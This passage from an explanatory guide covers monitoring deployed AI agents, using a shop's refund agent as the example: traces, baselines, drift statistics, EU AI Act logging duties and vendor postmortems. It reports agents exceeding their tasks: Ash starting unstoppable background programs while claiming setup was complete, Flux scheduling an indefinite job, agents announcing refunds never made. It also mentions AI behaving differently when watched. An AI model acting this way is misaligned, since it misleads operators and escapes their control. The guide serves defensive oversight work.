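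The shop should therefore treat a new tool or workflow like any other software release. The agent may propose a change, but the change goes live only after it passes a fixed set of safety tests that the agent can't edit and a person approves it. The shop keeps the old version in case it needs to revert.

### One agent's error as another's evidence

Suppose the shop splits the refund job among three agents. One reads the customer's message, one applies the policy, and one pays. The reading agent turns "food sticks to my pan" into "pan damaged on arrival". The policy agent correctly applies the rule that damage on arrival qualifies for a full refund. The payment agent then receives two outputs that agree, but both rest on the same misreading. The error spreads within seconds, before a clerk could notice it.

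In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,600 annotated runs from seven multi-agent systems. They closely read 150 runs and identified 14 types of failure, which they sorted into three categories.

| Category | What it would look like in the shop |
|---|---|
| System design | Nobody has specified which agent may decide unclear cases |
| Misalignment between agents | The reading agent omits that the customer has used the pan for weeks |
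| Task verification | The payment agent never checks the claim against the original message |

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as saying that better models won't solve all of these problems, because even capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation. Cemri and colleagues also found that teams of agents often perform hardly better than a single agent on popular benchmarks. The shop may not need three agents for a routine refund.

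These failures are hard to spot from outside. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for such systems, found that failed runs often end without any error signal. Models asked afterwards to identify the cause sometimes disagreed.

### Two agents that kept each other running

Agents can also keep each other running. Shapira and colleagues tried four ways to get their agents into an endless loop. When an agent called Ash had to watch its files until nothing changed, it stopped properly after about three minutes. When each check also changed a file, Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another attempt, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for messages from a second Flux, but ended the conversation after about six minutes.

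The last attempt succeeded. A researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. The case shows that an outsider could start such a conversation and that neither agent ended it. It doesn't show that agents start these conversations by themselves, because Ash and Flux were following an instruction to keep replying.

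Each message led to one reply, so the loop gain was exactly one. If three agents all answered every message, each message would lead to two replies, and the tenth round of replies would contain 1,024 messages. The conversation between Ash and Flux used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so a spending limit might not have stopped it for weeks. A better safeguard is for the scaffold to count the messages in each conversation and end it after, say, ten without human input. Background jobs need an expiry date from the moment the agent creates them.

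### Fewer messages or independent checks

Restricting what agents can send each other can stop errors from spreading. Like CaMeL's quarantined model, the shop's reading agent could send only fixed fields instead of a free summary. The policy agent then gets less text that could mislead it, but it may also lack a detail that doesn't fit the fields. A format that is too strict can therefore cause the failures that Cemri and colleagues describe as misalignment between agents. A link to the original message helps, as long as the receiving agent treats that message as untrusted text.

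Alternatively, a later agent can check the claim against the original evidence. If the policy agent reads the customer's message as well as the summary, it may notice that she never mentioned damage.

Discussion among agents is a weaker check because they influence one another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents estimated probabilities. In one case, mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another, agents in a chain produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had real evidence. A group that sought consensus settled near the midpoint. These individual cases don't show how common each problem is, but it still seems sensible to have each agent record its answer before it sees the others'.

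*The Six Sigma Agent* relies on redundancy and consensus. If three agents each make a mistake in 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But if all three retrieve the same wrong note about the frying pan, they may well make the same mistake about the refund. So at least one agent should work without the shared memory, using only the customer's message, the order and the policy. When it disagrees with the other two, the scaffold should send the case to a clerk instead of letting them outvote it.

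## Records of what the agent did

Suppose a clerk discovers in May that the agent wrongly refunded a worn frying pan in March. To find out why, she needs the note the agent retrieved, the policy as it read that day, and the version of the model that made the decision. The shop may have changed all three since then, so she can reconstruct the decision only if the scaffold saved these details during the run.

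### One refund as a trace

Software engineers call such a record a *trace*. It consists of timed entries called *spans*, and one span can contain others, so each tool call appears inside the run that made it. A trace includes the trajectory, but also things the model never saw, such as the permission check. The kettle refund might produce this one:

```
invoke_agent  refund-agent, request 5127             0.0–9.6 s
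  versions    model requested: rented-model
              model that answered: rented-model-2026-05
              instructions 14, tools 9, refund policy 6
  notes read  none
  chat          model asks for the order             0.0–1.5 s
  execute_tool  look_up_order(48213)                 1.5–1.7 s
                access: read-only
                result: kettle, €39, delivered 12 days ago
  chat          model asks for the rule              1.7–3.4 s
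  execute_tool  search_policy("damaged on arrival")  3.4–3.8 s
                access: read-only
                result: full refund within 30 days
  chat          model asks for the refund            3.8–5.6 s
  check         amount, date, customer: allowed      5.6–5.7 s
  execute_tool  refund(48213, 39)                    5.7–7.0 s
                access: refunds to the original card
                result: confirmed, payment P-90114
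  chat          model writes the reply               7.0–8.6 s
  execute_tool  send_reply                           8.6–8.9 s
  chat          model reports that it has finished   8.9–9.6 s
  cost          €0.21
outcome (added later): no complaint after 60 days
```

The names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines a common format for records of running software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also has fields for the agent's version, the conversation and the number of tokens. It has separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that answered, because a request for a general name can be answered by a specific release. In its examples, a request for "gpt-4" gets an answer from "gpt-4-0613". If the second name changes, the shop knows it has a new model, even if nobody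 announced it.

The format has no field for the refund policy or the eventual outcome, so the shop has to add those fields itself. A version number for the standing instructions is reliable only if staff remember to raise it with every edit. The scaffold can instead calculate a fingerprint of the text, a short code that changes if even one character is edited.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where their status was still "Development" and they had no official release by 21 August. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and every later version up to 1.41 made more changes. A weekly report that searches for an old field name may find nothing and show zero errors. The shop should therefore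 store the version of the conventions with each trace and treat a sudden absence of data as a fault.

### From traces to a baseline

To build a baseline, the shop can take four weeks of traces, about 8,000 requests, and calculate the approval rate, average refund, number of tool calls, cost per run and share of cases that go to a clerk. It also needs these figures for each product group, because a jump in kettle refunds may hardly affect the overall figures. Figures for smaller groups are less certain. If kettles make up 5% of requests, the baseline contains 400 of them, and chance alone moves their approval rate by about 2.4 percentage points, compared with half a point for all requests. The shop needs to know the size of this chance variation before it can test statistically whether a later week is different.

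The four weeks also have to be normal. If the shop chooses January, returns of unwanted Christmas presents may distort the figures. If the agent is already refunding worn pans by mistake, the baseline will include those refunds as normal, so clerks should first review a random sample of the agent's decisions.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards institute, describes what practitioners find difficult, based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Participants wanted thresholds that trigger a review when a system moves too far from its baseline, but one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The report doesn't test any solutions.

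A baseline can also describe the order of an agent's actions. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds one from the tool calls in normal runs. It first checks whether a new run uses the tools in a familiar order, then whether the steps make sense together. A refund issued before the order lookup would fail the first check. The second check should catch a refund for "damage on arrival" when the complaint describes wear, even though the tools ran in the right order.

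The researchers tested the system on a medical agent and a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours for each. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate into one number with a maximum of 1, were 0.93 and 0.96. As with the fraud monitor, precision would be lower in the shop, where abnormal runs are rarer. If precision and detection rate were both 93% on the full medical set, precision would fall to about 37% with 20 abnormal runs among 2,000.

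The method for learning the order of tools can add relationships between tools from new runs but never removes old ones, so a bad sequence that gets into the baseline remains acceptable until someone rebuilds the baseline.

### Outcomes that arrive late

The trace records a confirmed payment within seconds, but the shop may take weeks to learn whether the payment was correct. If the agent refunds a €12 mug instead of the €39 kettle, the customer may not notice until she reads her card statement. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who say that correct answers for live systems are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

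This delay makes recent weeks look better than they were. Suppose the agent pays the wrong amount in 12 of a week's 1,200 refunds, and complaints reveal 10% of these errors within a week and half within four weeks. After one week, the shop knows of about one error, so the error rate seems to be 0.1%. Three weeks later, the rate for the same refunds seems to be 0.5%. To compare weeks fairly, the shop should count only complaints that arrived within a fixed period after each refund, such as four weeks.

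It also has to keep the traces long enough. If it deletes them after four weeks, at least 30% of the errors in this example will be discovered after their traces are gone. Each trace should contain the payment number so that a clerk with a complaint can find the right run.

Complaints give a one-sided picture, however, because a customer who gets €39 she wasn't entitled to is unlikely to write in. A clerk can find such cases by reviewing 50 random decisions a week. This works well for common mistakes but finds few rare ones. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the clerk will find only six or seven in three months.

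### How much to keep

Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to record every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that sign up its clients. They give no storage figures, and the storage needed depends heavily on how the scaffold saves the text. If a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, saving the model's full input at every step takes about 5 million tokens, because all the earlier text is saved again each time. Saving each piece of text once takes 100,000.

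The shop's 2,000 weekly runs produce about 12 MB of text, at roughly 1,500 tokens per request and four bytes per token, and the shop can easily store that much. Storage becomes a constraint for companies with millions of long runs. Examining the records usually costs more than storing them, because it takes a second model or a person.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring risky agents closely and others lightly. An agent that summarises meetings doesn't need the same records as one that checks loan applications. They point to network security, where companies may log one data packet in 1,000. They also describe how Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a thorough one only on the small share that looked risky.

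Keeping only a sample of runs works for estimating averages but loses rare events. If the shop kept one run in 100, it would have only an 18% chance of keeping any of the 20 fraudulent claims in a week. A sample of one in ten would include two of them on average, but that may still not reveal the fraud, because the evidence is that several claims share an address or a card. The 20 claims form 190 pairs, and the sample would include both claims in only about two of those pairs.

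If the scaffold waits until a run has ended before deciding whether to keep its record, it can keep every run with an error, a blocked tool call or a large refund, and a random share of the rest. OpenTelemetry lists the details that should be available for making this decision earlier, when a span begins, such as the operation and the requested model, but none of them shows whether the run will go wrong.

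Keeping every unusual run but only a sample of the others makes the stored runs unrepresentative. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 weekly runs are unusual and the shop keeps them all, along with 5% of the other 1,800. Unusual runs then make up 69% of the 290 on file, so the shop has to count each ordinary run 20 times when it calculates its baseline. For an agent that handles money, it is better to keep a short entry for every run, with the versions, tool calls, amounts and memory notes, and to keep the full text for only a sample.

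### Checking the agent's account

When the agent tells a customer that it has refunded €39, its message doesn't prove that any money moved. The scaffold's record of the tool call is better evidence, and the payment service's ledger is better still. Ordinary software can compare the three every night.

| Agent and scaffold | Payment service | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reply promises €39, but there is no refund call | No payment | The agent announced a refund it never made |
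| Refund call timed out | €39 paid | The payment went through, and a retry would pay twice |
| One refund of €39 | Two payments of €39 | A retry did pay twice |
| No run | €39 paid | Someone used the credential outside the scaffold |

The same comparison helps locate the fault in the case of the renamed delivery field. The trace shows that the lookup returned an empty date, while the order database still contains the correct one, so the fault must lie between them. If the scaffold had saved only the agent's explanation, the shop's record would say that the parcel never arrived.

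The agent must not be able to edit these records. Liu and colleagues collect records at a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools, without needing access to the model's prompts or reasoning. The model's written reasoning can help explain a decision, but it can't confirm what happened outside the model. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who worry that an AI system might behave differently when it detects monitoring, which is another reason to record its actions independently.

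The record should also include people's actions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, and that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture this. If a clerk approves a €900 refund, the shop should save her approval, what her screen showed and whether she could see the original complaint.

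### Split records and personal data

No single company has the whole record. The model's developer knows when it changed the model, the shop has the tool calls, and the payment service knows where the money went. Rao and colleagues describe logging across such distributed systems as a barrier to monitoring. Privacy law or promises to customers may also prevent companies from sharing their logs. The shop can ask for a contract term that gives it advance notice of model changes, and it can send the same request number to every service so that it can match their records later. Matching by time alone is unreliable because the services' clocks may differ.

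The most informative parts of a trace are often the most private. A customer may explain that she is returning a mattress because of back surgery, and her words end up in the trace. OpenTelemetry makes recording messages and standing instructions optional. Leaving messages out protects customers' privacy, but then a clerk can't check whether the agent understood the complaint.

The shop can keep the messages separately, with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date. In the main log, it can replace each address and card number with a code, always using the same code for the same value, so that two claims from one address still match. The codes won't match if a fraudster spells the address slightly differently, and they don't make the log anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's activity could identify its user even without a name. Srikumar and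 Nguyen therefore want any shared format for traces to specify from the start what companies log, who can read it and how long they keep it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some records for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include AI for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and certain AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent the same shop used to sort job applications probably would be.

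Under the Act, the *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system and is roughly the operator, though a company that builds its own agent on a rented model may be both provider and deployer.

| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Make sure the system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12) | Provider |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer |
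| Monitor the system in use and, where relevant, inform the provider (Article 26) | Deployer |
| Collect and review experience from the system's use (Article 72) | Provider |

According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49) — High-risk AI systems*, the logs required by Article 12 of the AI Act must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep these logs for at least six months unless other laws, particularly those on personal data, provide otherwise. A deployer therefore can't assume that the AI Act allows it to keep every customer message for six months.

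In July 2026 the European Union postponed most of these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 72 by name, so the provider's monitoring duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it does postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so this duty probably has little practical effect yet. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

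Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company that relies on this exemption will need version records that show what it has changed since then. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

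## Detecting that a deployed agent has changed

The shop's traces show that the refund agent approved 60% of requests in January and 66% in June. There are four possible causes:

- The developer has replaced the model or altered how it runs.
- The shop has edited the standing instructions or updated the scaffold.
- A tool has changed, or the data behind it, including the notes in memory.
- Customers are sending different requests.

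All four last from one run to the next, unlike goal drift, which happens within a run.

A change in the mix of requests could explain the whole increase. Suppose the agent approves 90% of claims for damaged goods and 40% of requests from people who changed their minds. If 40% of January's requests are damage claims, the overall approval rate is 60%. If a bad batch of kettles raises that share to 52% in June, the overall rate becomes 66%, even though the agent treats each kind of request as before. The shop can check this by applying June's approval rate for each group to January's mix of requests. In this example the result is 60%, the same as January's overall rate.

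The groups should come from a form that the customer fills in. If the agent sorts the requests itself and starts to mistake worn pans for damaged ones, the figures will show a rise in damage reports that did not happen.

### A fixed set of test cases

To rule out customers as the cause, the shop can save a few hundred real requests, have clerks write down the correct decision for each, and give the same requests to the agent every week. It should run each request twice, once with saved tool results and once with the live tools and a payment service that moves no real money.

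| What changed | Test with saved tool results | Test with live tools | Live approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Instructions or scaffold | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Tools, data or memory | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Customers | Same | Same | Changes |

A new model and new instructions produce the same pattern, but the version entries in the traces show which changed. If both changed, the shop can run the new model with the old instructions. It may not be able to run the old model with the new instructions, because developers withdraw old versions. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay about early versions of ChatGPT's models, notes that OpenAI kept dated versions available for only a few months.

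The tests also have to give the agent the original date. The kettle in order 48213 had arrived 12 days before the customer wrote, so a refund was correct. If the test runs five weeks later and the agent sees the current date, it should refuse the refund, and the test will record a false failure. For the runs with live tools, the agent also needs a copy of its current memory. With an empty memory, it might decide every frying pan case correctly while the live agent keeps copying old mistakes from its memory.

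Even a well-maintained set of requests can reveal changes only in how the agent handles requests like those in the set. If it contains no requests about furniture and the agent begins to mishandle chairs, the results of both tests will stay the same, and the shop will wrongly attribute the problem to its customers.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose the agent gets 5% of test runs wrong in January and 7% in June. The shop wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size (the *power* of the test), and accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. The number of runs in each group is then roughly

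n ≈ 2.8² · [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₂−p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84, which sets the power at 80%.

| Failure rates | Runs in each group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | about 8,100 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |

If each test run costs €0.21, as the kettle refund did, 2,200 runs cost about €460. The shop handles nearly as many live requests in a week, but it doesn't know which decisions were wrong until a clerk checks them.

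Comparing results case by case can reduce the number of runs needed to detect a change. Suppose the old and new versions each run the same 1,000 cases once. The new version fails 50 cases that the old one passed and passes 30 that the old one failed, so the failure rate rises from 5% to 7%. The difference isn't statistically significant if the shop treats the results as two separate groups, but it is if the shop looks only at the 80 cases that changed. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

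The number of changed answers is also informative, because it can be larger than the change in accuracy suggests. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Some answers change even between runs of the same version. When asked the same opinion questions twice, the March version of GPT-3.5 answered 2.8% of them differently the second time, and the June version 7.0%.

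The shop should therefore begin by running its test set twice on the same agent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. He asked two small open models a fixed set of questions, such as whether they would accept being switched off. On questions about self-interest, two readings of an unchanged model typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Running the same model on different servers also shifted readings by up to about 3 points.

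Kaplan asked each of these questions in six wordings but counted the six answers as one independent observation, because a model that misunderstands one wording will often misunderstand the others. If the shop writes 200 cases in 11 wordings each, it has 2,200 runs. If the correlation between wordings of the same case is 0.3, those runs give only about as much information as 550 independent runs (2,200 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.3)).

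The test must also use the live agent's settings. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and asked whether it would take more resources or access than its task required. It gave the acceptable answer less often than a version trained only on correct advice, by about 1 percentage point with written reasoning switched on and 30 points with it switched off. The model was small and Kaplan changed it on purpose, but an operator who switches off reasoning to save money should still rerun the tests first.

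### Comparing the mix of actions

An approval rate can stay the same while the agent changes in other ways. Suppose the refund agent ends its runs like this:

| Outcome | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 60% | 60% |
| Refusal | 30% | 20% |
| Handover to a clerk | 10% | 20% |

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* turns such a difference into one number. If P is January's mix, Q is June's and M is the average of the two, then

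JSD = ½ · D(P‖M) + ½ · D(Q‖M)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the measurements of drift in conversations. Used directly on January and June, D would become infinite if the agent did something in June that it never did in January. Comparing each month with the average avoids this. With logarithms to base 2, the result lies between 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no action in common.

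Here the divergence is about 0.02, roughly 50 times the average of 0.0004 between two groups of 2,000 runs from an unchanged agent. With 50 runs in each group, that average would be about 0.014, so 0.02 could easily be chance. A fixed alarm level therefore makes sense only for a fixed number of runs. Whoever responds to the alarm still needs the table to see which action changed. The shop can apply the same measure to the order in which the agent uses its tools.

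### Adding up small differences

The shop handles about 286 requests a day, so the daily approval rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. A common alarm, the three-sigma rule, goes off when a day's rate is more than three standard deviations from the baseline. For an increase, that means a rate above 68.7%. If the true rate rises permanently by one standard deviation, from 60% to 62.9%, the alarm takes about 44 days on average to go off.

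The rule is slow because it treats each day separately. Ten slightly high days in a row are suspicious, but none of them triggers the alarm. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds them up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here z(t) is how many standard deviations day t is above the baseline, and k is an allowance that the formula subtracts each day. With k = 0.5, an average day lowers the sum, and the max keeps it from going below zero. The alarm goes off when S exceeds 5.

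| Day | Approval rate | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 64.1% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 62.6% | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 65.2% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 61.7% | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 64.9% | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 64.4% | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 63.2% | 1.1 | 5.5, alarm |

No day in the table comes close to 68.7%. According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, a CUSUM with these settings finds a lasting shift of one standard deviation in 10.4 days on average. If both methods look only for increases, the CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, about one every 930 days for an unchanged agent, compared with about one every 741 days for the three-sigma rule.

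The allowance k should be half the shift that the shop wants to find. With that setting, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate finds a shift of that size sooner, according to Bourazas's lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026). A smaller k makes the chart better at finding smaller shifts but slower to react to large ones.

The slow drift from 60% to 66% over 24 weeks is harder to detect because the shift is at first far smaller than one standard deviation. The CUSUM would probably detect it after about two months, when the rate has reached roughly 62%. The renamed delivery field would trigger the CUSUM on the first day.

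A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects a fall in approvals, which would mean that the agent is turning away honest customers. After a new release, the shop can start the sums at 2.5 instead of zero. According to SigmaXL's figures, this cuts the time needed to detect an existing one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 days to 6.4, but the two sums together then produce a false alarm every 430 days instead of every 465.

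### Why alarms go off when nothing has changed

If the shop tests one figure every week at the 5% level, an unchanged agent has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With 20 figures, the shop should expect about 52 false alarms a year. Adding alarm rules to a chart also makes false alarms more frequent. SigmaXL calculates that a chart with eight rules gives a false alarm about every 88 observations, compared with every 370 for the three-sigma rule alone.

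Staff can create the same problem by checking a test result every hour and stopping as soon as it becomes significant. They can avoid this by fixing the number of runs beforehand or using a method designed for repeated checks, such as the CUSUM. However, 20 CUSUMs for detecting increases, each with a false alarm every 930 days, will together produce one about every seven weeks. The shop may therefore want a higher alarm limit for the less important figures.

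The run lengths above also assume that days are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains that this assumption often fails for deployed models because users adapt to earlier replies and tools feed results back into later requests. In the shop, one faulty batch of kettles produces similar claims for weeks, and returns may peak every Monday. High days then follow one another, and the CUSUM adds them up as if each were independent evidence.

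If similar claims arrive together, the daily rate might also have a standard deviation of 4 points instead of the 2.9 given by the formula for independent requests. A three-sigma alarm based on 2.9 would then go off about every 67 days instead of every 741. The shop should calculate the standard deviation from the differences it observed between days, compare Mondays with Mondays, and test the alarm on several months of old traces before relying on it.

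The shop should set a new baseline only after a change that it knows about and has checked. After it approves a new refund policy, for example, January's 60% no longer describes correct behaviour. Updating the baseline every month could avoid false alarms, but it would also hide a slow drift, just as comparing each week with the one before does.

### When the format changes

For their best-known result, Chen and colleagues gave 50 programming problems to GPT-4 and sent its answers directly to a website that runs and tests them. The share of answers that ran and passed fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June.

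The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the website from running it. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper didn't check whether the code itself was correct, and *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the paper had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, they found that the share of correct answers had risen from 52% for the earlier version to 70% for the June version.

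The essay makes a similar objection to the test on prime numbers, which at first contained only primes. On a new set of 500 non-primes, March's GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and June's nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither could do the task. Yet after Chen and colleagues added non-primes to their test, they still measured a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51%. The disagreement is probably due in part to the choice of numbers. The essay used only non-primes without small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were easy to recognise as non-prime.

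Users had suspected for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse. OpenAI's own tests may not have overlooked a fault, since formatting marks make code easier to read in a chat window. But the same marks break an operator's software if it expects bare code. The refund agent's tests should therefore record separately whether the scaffold could read the answer and whether the decision was right. If only the share of readable answers falls, a small repair to the scaffold may be enough.

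### Three faults in one month

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude models worse in August and September 2025, although the company hadn't released new versions of them.

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious mistakes into code.
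- New code from the same week exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chips, and the model sometimes dropped the most likely next word.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until the end of the month. The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August then sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour.

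Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The problem was probably hard to detect in the first weeks, when about 0.8% of requests were misrouted. If misrouted requests failed 10% of the time and all others 5%, the overall failure rate would rise from 5% to 5.04%, and detecting that would take about 4.7 million runs in each group. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 12,500 runs in each group would be enough.

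The average also hid how unevenly the fault affected users. Once a server had answered a user, later messages in the conversation tended to go to the same server, so a few people got bad answers repeatedly. An operator can look for this by comparing failure rates between customers or conversations.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems that serve customers. A customer can't see which server answers its requests, and the model's name in its traces would have stayed the same throughout. The customer's own weekly tests could have revealed a large effect, but probably not one limited to 0.8% of requests.

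### Three product changes in spring 2026

The next series of complaints concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on them on 14 April, before the company explained the cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software and settings around the model.

| In effect | What changed | Why tests didn't prevent it |
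|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic accepted the trade |
| 26 March to 10 April | In sessions left idle for over an hour, the scaffold deleted earlier reasoning at every turn instead of once | The bug needed an old session, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company |
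| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | The chosen evaluations showed no loss over several weeks |

Users again noticed the problems first. Each change affected different people at different times, so their reports seemed to describe a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic then removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the word limits caused a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 80% to 77%, an ordinary comparison would need about 2,900 runs of each version to detect it.

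Running the tests more times wouldn't have revealed the deleted reasoning if every test began with a fresh session. The refund agent could have a similar fault when a customer answers a question the next morning, so its test set should include a conversation with a long pause.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it edits Claude Code's instructions, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. It also plans to introduce risky changes gradually. An operator can do the same by giving a new version to 10% of customers, chosen at random. Both versions then serve the same mix of customers during the same weeks, so a seasonal change in requests can't explain a difference in their results.

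TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, used the company's own records of over 6,800 coding sessions to argue that the agent's performance had declined. Cases in which it gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. The timing of this rise fits the reduction in reasoning effort.

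Laurenzo linked the decline to a setting that hid the model's reasoning. In a Hacker News thread copied on Brian Lovin's website, the Claude Code team replied that the setting affected only the display, and that the missing text in stored logs had probably distorted the analysis. The agent could therefore seem to be reasoning less because the logs recorded less of its reasoning. A count of how often the agent gave up early depends less on that text, so it is stronger evidence.

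### The "Agent Drift" simulation

Faults like these begin with a particular change, but *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) describes a gradual decline in multi-agent systems even when nobody changes the model. Its widely repeated figures are that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that the success rate falls by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%.

These figures all come from simulation, not from deployed agents. Rath simulated 847 workflows, with behaviour modelled on GPT-4 and two Claude models, and calls the results "projected". How fast the simulated agents decline depends on the simulation's assumptions, and the very small p-values show only that the simulated groups differ from each other. The limitations section confusingly states that "our data derives from enterprise applications in financial services" and mentions observation windows of 18 months, as if the data came from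 real systems.

The mechanisms Rath proposes are plausible, and experiments on memory and past errors support some of them. But the evidence isn't strong enough for an operator to plan for a 42% loss or schedule a check at the 73rd interaction.

Rath also proposes an Agent Stability Index, a weighted average of 12 measures, each scored from 0 to 1, such as tool choice, length of replies and how often people step in. The alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three periods in a row. The baseline is the first 20 interactions. For the refund agent, chance alone would move an approval rate based on 20 requests by about 11 percentage points.

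The average can also hide a serious change. If the refund agent's score for stable tool choice fell from perfect to 0 while everything else stayed perfect, the index would drop only to about 0.92. Kaplan found the same weakness in a preliminary test, where the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change even though two of them clearly had. The shop should give refunds, refusals and handovers their own alarms, even though this means more false alarms.

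## Measuring fragility before and after release

The shop's weekly tests can reveal that the refund agent has changed, but an agent can also be fragile from its first day, even if its average success rate is high. Suppose the shop compares two agents on ten equally common kinds of request, and both decide 90% of cases correctly. Agent A is right in 90% of runs on every kind, while Agent B is always right on nine kinds and always wrong on the tenth, exchanges. The shop can see this difference by giving each agent the same request eight times.

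| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight tries (pass@8) | almost 100% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight tries (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Outcome consistency is the mean of (2p−1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

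The shop should usually prefer agent B. A few test runs will show that it can't handle exchanges, and the scaffold can then send exchange requests to a clerk. Agent A's mistakes can affect any customer, and two people with the same claim may get different answers. But B's advantage depends on the shop finding the weakness and recognising exchange requests when they arrive.

Agent A is better where ordinary software can check the result and discard a wrong one before it takes effect. With a perfect check, a second try raises A's success rate to 99%, while B fails on exchanges however often it tries. A coding agent with good tests meets this condition, but a refund agent meets it only if the check comes before the payment.

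### Four dimensions of reliability

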